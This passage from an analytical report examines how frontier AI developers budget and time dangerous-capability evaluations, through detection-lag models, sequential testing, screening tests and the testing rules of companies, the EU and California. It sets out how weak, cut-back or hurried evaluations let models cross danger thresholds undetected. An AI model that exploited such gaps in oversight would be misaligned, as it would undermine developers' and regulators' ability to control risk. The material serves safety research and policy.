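Bova, Di Stefano and Han use a scale from 0 to 10 with the danger threshold at 5. They compare a strong set of tests with one that is a quarter as sensitive, then repeat the comparison with sensitivity falling to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their published results:

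| Tests | Sensitivity from 5 to 6 | Sensitivity above 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Strong, cut above 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| Weak, cut above 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 levels |

In the last row, the chance of a miss is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) = 41%. The last column shows the detection lag, or how far models advance past the threshold before a test reveals that they crossed it. If danger rises by one level a year, a lag of 1.5 levels lasts a year and a half.

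Strong tests usually detect the crossing before level 6, so most of the harder tests can be dropped. Weak tests need those later chances to detect it. Without them, the weak tests' average lag falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27, but only because many late detections become misses, which the average leaves out. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings would think the cut had improved them.

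Moving the money the other way, to tests that are sensitive only above level 6, increases the lag by about one level, because models can then go from level 5 to level 6 almost unnoticed.

### Spreading tests to cover forecast error

Bova, Di Stefano and Han say that if developers could predict exactly how dangerous the next model would be, they should spend their whole testing budget on tests at that level and just below it. If the forecast is uncertain, developers should spread the money upward over the higher levels the model might plausibly reach.

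A small example shows how much a better forecast can save. Suppose sensitivity rises in proportion to spending, and the budget buys a sensitivity of 3 over one level or of 1 over three levels. The developer wants an estimate within one level of the truth. If the developer knows that the next model will reach level 7, it can spend the whole budget between 6 and 7 and succeed 95% of the time. If the model is equally likely to reach 7, 8 or 9, the same plan succeeds only 32% of the time, because tests below 7 can't show that a model has reached 8 or 9. Spreading the budget evenly from 6 to 9 succeeds 63% of the time. Reaching 95% would take three times the budget, so in this example an exact forecast saves two thirds of the cost.

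Even with a fairly confident forecast, it is better to split the budget across levels. If level 7 has a probability of 80%, and levels 8 and 9 have 10% each, the best plan spends about a fifth of the budget above level 7. Compared with spending everything on level 7, this raises the overall success rate only from 76% to 78%, but it raises the chance of correctly measuring a surprisingly strong model from zero to about one in four.

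Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that concentrating tests on the expected capability level can also make later forecasts worse. Biased tests produce biased forecasts, so a developer that underestimates today's model will also aim its next tests too low. An overly narrow forecast lets this bias build up, and a developer that trusts past trends too much will be late to notice a sudden acceleration.

Spending the whole budget on tests at the danger threshold has a different drawback. While models are well below the threshold, they fail every test, so the developer can't see how fast they are approaching it. The developer may then conclude that the danger is distant and cut the testing budget. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend dividing each period's money between tests near the current estimated level and harder ones. The harder tests are worth including because progress could speed up. The *International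 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau near current capabilities to a dramatic acceleration.

Some of the testing budget could go toward more precise tests, which reveal a change in trend sooner. When Epoch AI simulated a sudden acceleration in capabilities, its method usually detected the change within two to three months. Increasing the noise in the simulated scores eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Reducing noise by asking more questions would be expensive, since cutting random noise to an eighth takes 64 times as many questions.

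The formula for F assumes that failing the harder tests is unrelated to a model's chance of passing the easier ones, which is a weakness for all these plans. Real tests often fail for a shared reason, such as bad prompts. If there is a 20% chance that poor elicitation spoils every test, spending more on tests of the same kind cannot bring the chance of a miss below 20%.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han also assume that tests never raise false alarms and that one scale can describe all dangers. They could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. Developers can therefore use their formula to compare ways to spend a budget, but not yet to calculate their actual chance of missing a danger.

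### What happens when competition cuts the budget?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han also simulate a developer under pressure to release its models before its rivals do. Spending on new tests starts high, then falls quickly as models become more capable and an early release becomes more profitable.

The evaluations seem to improve for a while, because the early spending paid for tests of levels that no model had reached, and the underestimate shrinks as models advance into that well-tested range. In the simulation, models outgrow those tests just past the danger threshold. Sensitivity then drops sharply, the underestimate grows rapidly, and the developer has very little chance of detecting the crossing. The developer's record looks best shortly before its tests stop working, so a good record is a poor reason to cut spending on harder tests.

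The simulation assumes that spending falls and shows what would follow, so it is not evidence that competition causes the cuts. To support that claim, Bova, Di Stefano and Han rely on earlier theoretical work on technology races and on signs such as the short time that leading companies give outside evaluators.

Competition may also make forecasts less accurate. If companies release fewer models with larger jumps between them, evaluators have fewer chances to learn how danger grows with general capability. A developer that puts off building hard tests will also have less time to build them and will know less about the trend when deciding which levels to cover.

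### Dropping the hardest tasks first

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) used METR's data on time horizons to simulate a budget cut in more detail. Bova first related each task's running cost to the time a skilled person needs to complete it, adjusting for failed runs, which usually cost less. When that time doubled, the cost roughly doubled.

This rule makes long tasks take up most of the budget. Bova defines a "gold standard" evaluation as one that covers everything from tasks the model solves 90% of the time to tasks it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, the simulated evaluators drop the longest tasks first. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 10 hours. On METR's curve, the full evaluation then runs from tasks of about 4.4 hours to tasks of 360 hours. With the same number of tasks in every doubling of length, Bova's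 cost rule gives:

| Share of the full budget | Longest task | Share of tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 hours | 100% |
| 50% | 182 hours | 85% |
| 25% | 93 hours | 69% |
| 10% | 40 hours | 50% |

A developer could cut its spending by 90% and still run half the tasks, but it would lose every task longer than the model's time horizon. The model usually fails these longer tasks.

How much this matters depends on how the developer turns the results into an estimate. Bova compares two methods. The first, which Bova considers close to current practice, is a weighted score that adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, with more weight on harder levels. The second is a logistic estimate, which is the 50% time horizon from METR's fitted curve.

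Suppose a test has five levels with weights from 1 to 5, and a model exactly at the danger threshold solves 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the tasks at these levels. Its weighted score is 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the developer sets the alarm at 5.5. If a budget cut removes the two hardest levels, the same model scores only 3.8. The maximum score falls to 6, so a model now needs 92% of the maximum to trigger the alarm. A logistic curve fitted to the three remaining solve rates would still place the model at the danger threshold.

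Bova's simulations, which test a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030, showed the same pattern. The weighted score worked well with close to a full budget, but with less money it detected the crossing late, and often not before the simulation ended. The logistic estimate had no such lag, even under large budget cuts. If this held for real tests, a developer could save most of the cost of its longest tasks by changing how it analyses the shorter ones.

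### Would the logistic estimate work as well on real models?

The simulation makes the logistic estimate look better than it would be in practice, because Bova generated the successes and failures from a logistic curve. An estimator that assumes the right curve can reconstruct the missing part from the rest, but the results of real models may not follow a logistic curve.

Bova also gave every simulated model a curve with the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied considerably. Later evidence partly supports this simplification. METR left out each group of similar tasks in turn, fitted curves to the rest, and predicted success on the group left out. A single slope for all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that the 50% and 80% horizons in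 METR's original data grew at about the same rate, as they would if the slope stayed constant.

But a common slope doesn't guarantee an accurate horizon for the strongest model. METR fitted several other reasonable curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimated 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. Removing the tasks that METR had made public lowered the model's horizon by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of its high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. The same change moved most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Since a few tasks can change the estimate this much, it's risky to leave out all the longest ones.

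*How to game the METR plot* gives an older example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because its failure on every two-to-four-hour task lowered the whole curve. An evaluator who had dropped those longer tasks to save money would probably have reported a longer horizon. Overestimating a model's capability is the safer error, but dropping the same tasks would underestimate a model that did unusually well on them.

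Bova's danger threshold is also far longer than any existing test task. It is a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours, which is more than seven 40-hour weeks. None of METR's roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. On the curve from the 40-hour example, a model at the threshold would solve 91% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with half that horizon would solve 83%. With 30 such tasks, each score would have a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so the developer could hardly tell the two models apart. The logistic estimate can compensate for some missing hard tasks, but a developer near this threshold would still need much longer tasks than METR has.

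The rate of progress is now the most outdated assumption. Bova used METR's original trend, a doubling roughly every seven months, which would multiply the time horizon by 2.4 in nine months. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. At seven months per doubling, the 59-minute horizon of early 2025 would reach 291 hours in late 2029. A projection that starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and uses METR's later rate for models since 2023 would reach 291 hours in late 2027.

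Faster growth doesn't change which estimate needs the hardest tasks, but it makes budgets inadequate sooner. If cost doubles whenever task length doubles, a full evaluation's cost rises 3.3-fold a year at Bova's rate and 6.9-fold at the later, faster rate. A budget that just covers a full evaluation now would cover 30% of one in a year at Bova's rate and 14% at the later rate. Bova's assumption is near the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found for how fast the cost of testing the best models rises.

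### When is a test worth its cost?

A developer can compare very different tests by how much each would improve its decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal would reduce expected loss if used in the best possible way. By this definition, even a perfectly accurate test has no value if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result.

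*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies this idea to choosing a language model for each task. On 150 management tasks from a benchmark of freelance software work, choosing models by their past success rates led to a total cost of $70,625, only about $1,000 less than using the best single model throughout. The past success rates were informative, but they rarely changed the choice enough to matter. Knowing in advance how each model would do on each task would have saved roughly another $35,000.

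For a dangerous capability, the decision is whether to run a full evaluation or rely on the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a new model is 40% on some test, the threshold is 60%, and the harm from missing a model above the threshold is valued at 1,000 times the cost of a full evaluation. If the evaluation would reliably detect such a model, it is worth running whenever the chance that the true score is above 60% is greater than 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss from skipping it is then greater than its cost.

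| Distribution of forecast errors | Chance of a score above 60% | Expected loss, in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| Normal, standard deviation 6.4 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 13 | 6.2% | 62 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom, scale 6.4 | 2.6% | 26 |

The standard deviation of 6.4 points corresponds to the median error of the hinted scaling laws. With normally distributed errors of that size, the developer could barely justify skipping the evaluation. It would save the cost of one evaluation but accept an expected loss of 0.9, for a net gain of a tenth of an evaluation's cost. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 would save almost the whole cost. Reducing it from 13 to 7 would save nothing, because the expected loss would still be about 2 and the developer would have to run the evaluation.

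The Student t distribution in the last row is similar to a normal distribution near the center, but it has many more extreme errors. Its median error is 4.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.4, yet its expected loss is about 29 times as large. A developer that knows only its median error can't tell which row describes its forecasts.

A short record of past forecasts doesn't settle this either. Even if forecast errors follow the Student t distribution, there is a 34% chance that none of 20 independent forecasts will miss by more than 20 points.

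The figure of 1,000 evaluations is invented, and nobody knows how large the loss from missing a dangerous capability would be. If it were 100,000 evaluations, skipping the test would carry an expected loss of about 3 evaluations even with the forecast that has a standard deviation of 5, so the developer should run the test. Forecasts are therefore least able to replace inexpensive evaluations of severe dangers.

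### Screening before a full evaluation

A cheap test can resolve much of the uncertainty in a forecast's tails. For the earlier Student t forecast, suppose that a 100-question screening test costs a tenth as much as the full evaluation, and that the developer runs the full evaluation only if the model scores at least 50% on the screening test.

About 16% of such models would go on to the full evaluation, so average spending would be 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26 evaluations. A few dangerous models would miss the full evaluation because of an unlucky score, but the expected loss from this is less than 0.1. Including that loss, screening costs about a third as much as always running the full evaluation, and it avoids nearly all of the expected loss of 26 from running no test.

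This works only if the screening test draws out the model's ability as well as the full evaluation does. If weak prompts or a small token budget lower the screening scores by 10 points, the expected loss from missed crossings rises to almost 4 evaluations, and the developer would do better to skip the screening and always run the full evaluation. Lowering the limit from 50% to 40% would correct for this, but if the screening test is in fact unbiased, about half the models with this forecast would then go on to the full evaluation.

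### Stopping when the answer is clear

A developer can also start the full test and stop once the result is clear, which statisticians call sequential testing. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes several stopping rules. One ends the test when there is high confidence that the model is above or below a threshold. Another ends it when the score is precise enough. A third, the futility rule, ends it when further questions are unlikely to show a meaningful difference.

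If an evaluator calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of questions and stops when it excludes the threshold, every look at the data is another chance to be misled by luck. With five equally spaced looks, the chance of a false result rises from 5% to about 14%. Arviv and colleagues use a method from clinical trials that requires stronger evidence at every look. For five looks, the result has to be at least 2.41 standard errors from the threshold instead of 1.96, which brings the overall chance of a false result back to 5%.

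They tested their method on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the questions. In a search for promising models, they stopped testing any model that was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This took 30% of the questions, compared with 50% for measuring every model that precisely.

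The sequential test usually needed no more than 40% of the questions for pairs of models that differed by more than 2 points, but it typically needed all of them for pairs that differed by less than 1.2 points. It separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, chosen in advance to save money, separated only 55%.

An older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald shows how the number of questions depends on a model's distance from the threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a true score of 60%, which is dangerous, from one of 50%, which is not. Each correct answer adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to a running total, and each wrong answer changes it by log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The evaluator clears the model if the total falls to −4.55 and raises the alarm if it reaches 2.99. These limits give a 1% chance of clearing a model at 60% and a 5% chance of a false alarm at 50%.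 A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 385 questions, whatever the model's score. Wald's rule needs on average:

| True score | Questions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32 |
| 40% | 75 |
| 50% | 205 |
| 55% | about 330 |

The evaluator can get these savings without a forecast, because the model's answers show how far it is from the threshold. A better forecast can therefore add less. It matters most when even a short test is expensive, or when the developer has to book experts and equipment before the first result arrives.

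A forecast can still shorten a sequential test. If the forecaster gives odds of 20 to 1 that the model's true score is 50% rather than 60%, the running total can start at −log 20, or −3.0, instead of zero. A model with a true score of 40% then needs only about 26 questions instead of 75. But if the true score is 60%, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 1% to about 21%.

Other methods use predictions without taking that risk. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions learned from earlier models to decide which questions to ask. Poor predictions waste questions, but the confidence intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for comparing many models at once, which holds even if the evaluator drops weak models along the way, as long as the decision to drop them depends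 only on scores already observed.

The method of Cordero Encinar and colleagues, which uses earlier models' results to pick informative questions, can also set the number of questions automatically. Testing stops once the estimated score has stayed within a narrow range over the latest answers and the 95% interval for the score is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. In the experiments, the range was half a percentage point and the width varied from 0.5 to 3 points. For the same average number of questions, the method had smaller errors than the alternatives. *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, by Tironi and colleagues, cites the method for setting test size automatically.

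This rule suits a developer that wants an accurate score. It would waste questions for a developer that only needs to know whether a model is below a capability threshold, because it measures a model that scores 20% as precisely as one that scores 59%. That developer could instead stop testing when the whole interval is below the threshold. However, the interval's width depends on the assumption that new models behave like old ones, so a model with unusual skills could pass with a misleadingly narrow interval.

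Early stopping could save the most money in human uplift trials, where every participant is expensive, and medical researchers already stop trials this way. But when few participants succeed, there is little data for an early decision. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, nine of 153 participants completed the central tasks. Halfway through, the researchers would probably have seen four or five successes across both groups, too few to show whether the language models were helping.

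## What do company policies and laws say about when to test?

The leading AI developers began with fixed rules for when to test their models and have since moved toward rules that rely more on judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies. The policies are mostly voluntary, and the laws that now cover some of these companies rarely specify how often they must test.

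### Anthropic's testing interval

Anthropic has changed both its testing interval and the part that forecasts play in it.

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic planned a full assessment | Role of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Needed to check a sixfold safety buffer |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After a fourfold rise, or after six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | Informal forecasts up to the next round |
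| 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus earlier analysis of much more capable models | Expected progress can count as crossing one threshold |

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year under the first version. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve elicitation, but some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that its methods could not yet give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

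Anthropic's rule therefore depended on a forecast the company could not make. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure and doubled the time limit to six months, because testing every three months had led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. To check the compute trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, it used a scaling law in reverse, converting the model's measured performance into an amount of compute.

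In the invented power law from the start of this report, quadrupling compute lowers the loss from 2.43 to 2.28. If the developer measured the new loss 1% too high, it would underestimate effective compute by about a fifth and might conclude that the model had not yet reached the trigger. The conversion from loss to effective compute also depends on which tasks the developer includes. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

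A model below the trigger needed no further testing. For a model above it, Anthropic had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve and how well models would do on the same tests when the next round began. It aimed to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. The forecasts were part of the full assessment, so Anthropic could not use them to postpone it, but they could lead to an earlier one. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready.

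Anthropic also allowed itself a simpler way to rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research, which was to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut stops working as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but reported that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like.

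### The policy in late 2026

Version 3.4 no longer contains the fourfold trigger. Its main timing rule is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It includes the results of capability evaluations, but Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests it will run.

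Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis outside this schedule in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish, and it may reach it some time after its staff start using the model.

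Anthropic's policy does not let it wait more than six months for a Risk Report, whatever its forecasts predict. A forecast could influence whether the company chooses three months or six. The company also judges which models count as "significantly more capable", because the policy gives no numerical threshold.

The old and new rules can differ greatly when progress is fast. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of the normal ninefold. At the normal rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a report every six months would come sooner than a test under the old compute trigger. At the doubled rate, a fourfold rise takes less than four months, and compute rises ninefold in six months, which exceeds the sixfold buffer of 2023. Anthropic would then depend on its separate analyses to catch a dangerous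 model between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

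On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

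The argument for acting on expected progress is that benchmarks lag behind the research that produces new models. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A company that waited for test results to confirm faster progress could lose months that it could have spent preparing safeguards.

The earlier evidence was very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective compute by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two. No evaluation described in this report could reliably detect that difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in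 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that they had not.

Outsiders can't yet judge how good the forecast behind the November decision was. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts of metrics for future models. Even later, it will be hard to check a forecast that Anthropic would cross the threshold, because the company revised the threshold's definition in both April and July 2026.

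Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is meant to slow self-improvement, but it also gives evaluators time to test a new model before developers use it to improve the next generation. Fourteen days would barely be enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations.

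### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets no fixed interval. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It fully assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

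To decide when to test, Google DeepMind examines versions of the model as they complete post-training. It considers their origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This saves money on minor updates, but it can miss a skill that improves much faster than general benchmark scores, as GPT-5.5's cyber abilities did.

Google DeepMind also has to allow for progress after the assessment. It calls its most serious capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one, meant to warn that models may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If the critical level corresponds to 70% on some test, and the company thinks scores could rise by 20 points before it tests again, it should set the alert at 50%. If faster progress could add 35 points, it should lower the alert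 to 35% or test sooner. Its framework allows both.

An alert threshold therefore depends on a forecast, though Google DeepMind does not publish a formula for it. A more accurate forecast would let the company set the alert closer to the critical level and respond to fewer false alarms.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind investigates how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far away and its risks are acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but the company makes the adjustment after seeing the result, when it has a model to release. An outsider can't easily tell whether the new threshold reflects a better forecast or the company's convenience. Publishing the expected rate of progress before each assessment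 would make this easier to judge.

The 2026 version also introduces "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical levels but still mark significant risks. These may provide additional warning, although a model could still pass both levels between two assessments.

### OpenAI and the use of precaution

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 draft, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead calls for them when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable.

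OpenAI has to forecast what is "plausible" before it can decide whether to test at all. For deployments that qualify, it begins with automated evaluations and sets a score on each that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. It can then carry out "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming or human trials.

OpenAI can also add the safeguards without first determining whether the model needs them. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

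Anthropic had a similar rule. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections on this basis in May 2025. After Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, even if the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required one.

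Such precaution replaces some evaluation costs with safeguard costs. Suppose a conclusive human trial costs $500,000 and safeguards for one model cost $2 million, including the business lost when they block legitimate users. If the chance that the model is above the threshold is p, testing first costs an average of $500,000 + p × $2 million, while adding the safeguards immediately costs $2 million. Precaution is cheaper if p is above 75%. If the trial also delays the release, costing another $1 million, precaution is cheaper if p is above 25%.

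A forecast doesn't have to be very precise to save the cost of the trial here. If the developer is confident that p is between 60% and 90%, and a delay would be expensive, it knows enough to skip the trial and install the safeguards. Installing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary inconveniences users, but skipping both the trial and the safeguards because of a reassuring forecast could leave a dangerous model unprotected. The calculation assumes that the safeguards work, which the developer has to test separately.

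Once a company has built filters and monitoring for one model as a precaution, it can apply them to the next at a lower cost. It then has little reason to keep testing for a capability threshold it already assumes its models have crossed, and can spend the money on testing for the next threshold. Anthropic's policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need an even higher level of protection.

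But a developer that always skips the trial never checks its forecasts, so an occasional full trial would be worthwhile even after the safeguards are in place.

By the same logic, Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment before giving a model to a small group of trusted testers and rely on restricted access instead. It can do this if it judges the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a critical level.

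### Developers behind the frontier

Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, developers run cheap benchmarks first and use scaling laws to forecast when their models will exceed the thresholds for more serious testing. Magic, which develops coding models, adopted a simple benchmark trigger in 2024, committing to a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

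This approach suits companies behind the frontier better than those leading it, because stronger models already exist for them to learn from. A company behind the frontier can include other developers' models in its forecasts, which greatly improved the forecasts of the Delphi models' mathematics scores. It can also check what stronger models with similar benchmark scores could do in more expensive tests. If none of them was dangerous at that level, a low score on a cheap benchmark is fairly reassuring.

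The comparison is weaker if the company specialises. A model trained mainly on biology could have average scores on coding and general knowledge but be unusually good at designing proteins. A single coding benchmark would then be the wrong trigger for testing, even if the company could forecast the model's score accurately.

### Fixed intervals or flexible timing?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the French organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One company scored 10% on the frequency of its evaluations. SaferAI objects to waiting for a visible jump in capability before testing again.

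This objection applies most to rules that rely on staff to notice a change without testing for it. It applies less to Google DeepMind's rule, because the company checks for material changes after post-training, and to Anthropic's six-month limit, which holds whether or not anyone has noticed a jump. But when a schedule depends on the developer's judgement, the developer can delay a test that might hold up a release.

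The best argument for flexibility is Anthropic's experience that a strict three-month deadline encouraged hurried tests. A hurried test with poor elicitation can underestimate a model's capabilities, as can a late test. A fixed schedule can also waste money on testing a model that has hardly changed and miss one released the following week.

But Anthropic's experience is a better reason to give evaluators more time for each test than to leave longer gaps between tests. At METR's doubling time of about 130 days, extending the gap from three months to six adds 0.7 doublings of possible progress between assessments. A developer could avoid this by running short automated tests every month or two and starting a thorough assessment well before it is due. The short tests would provide the regular check that SaferAI wants, and the more expensive thorough assessments could wait until there was a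 reason to run them.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is binding on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods. The Act does not set an interval between evaluations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the more detailed rules. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

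Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, and may define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of users with access. If a light evaluation gives a worrying result, they have to investigate further.

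The Code also requires each signatory to define tiers of risk and forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts could help it prepare tests and safeguards in time, but it must still do the full assessment before release. Regulators could also compare the forecasts with later results.

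For their most capable models, signatories generally update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless a model has not changed. They must do so sooner if a change, such as new tools or a larger computing budget, materially undermines the case for the model's safety.

A signatory saves the most when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The signatory must show that it foresees no materially different danger, that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and that no other known difference makes the model riskier. It can then skip the usual independent external evaluation and the six-monthly update.

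Measurement error directly affects who qualifies. If two equally capable models each answer a separate set of 100 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. With no allowance for noise, a model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than an equally capable model on every one of ten independent benchmarks. A generous allowance would solve that problem but could let through a model that is really several points better. Longer tests, or a question-by-question comparison of the two models, would make a smaller allowance sufficient. Spending more on a cheap benchmark could therefore avoid a much more expensive evaluation.

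### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also regulates the timing of reports more than the timing of tests. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

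A developer covered by these rules must follow the framework it publishes, so a testing interval it chose voluntarily can become a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers its SB 53 obligations in a separate document. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a promised test to know whether it is legally binding.
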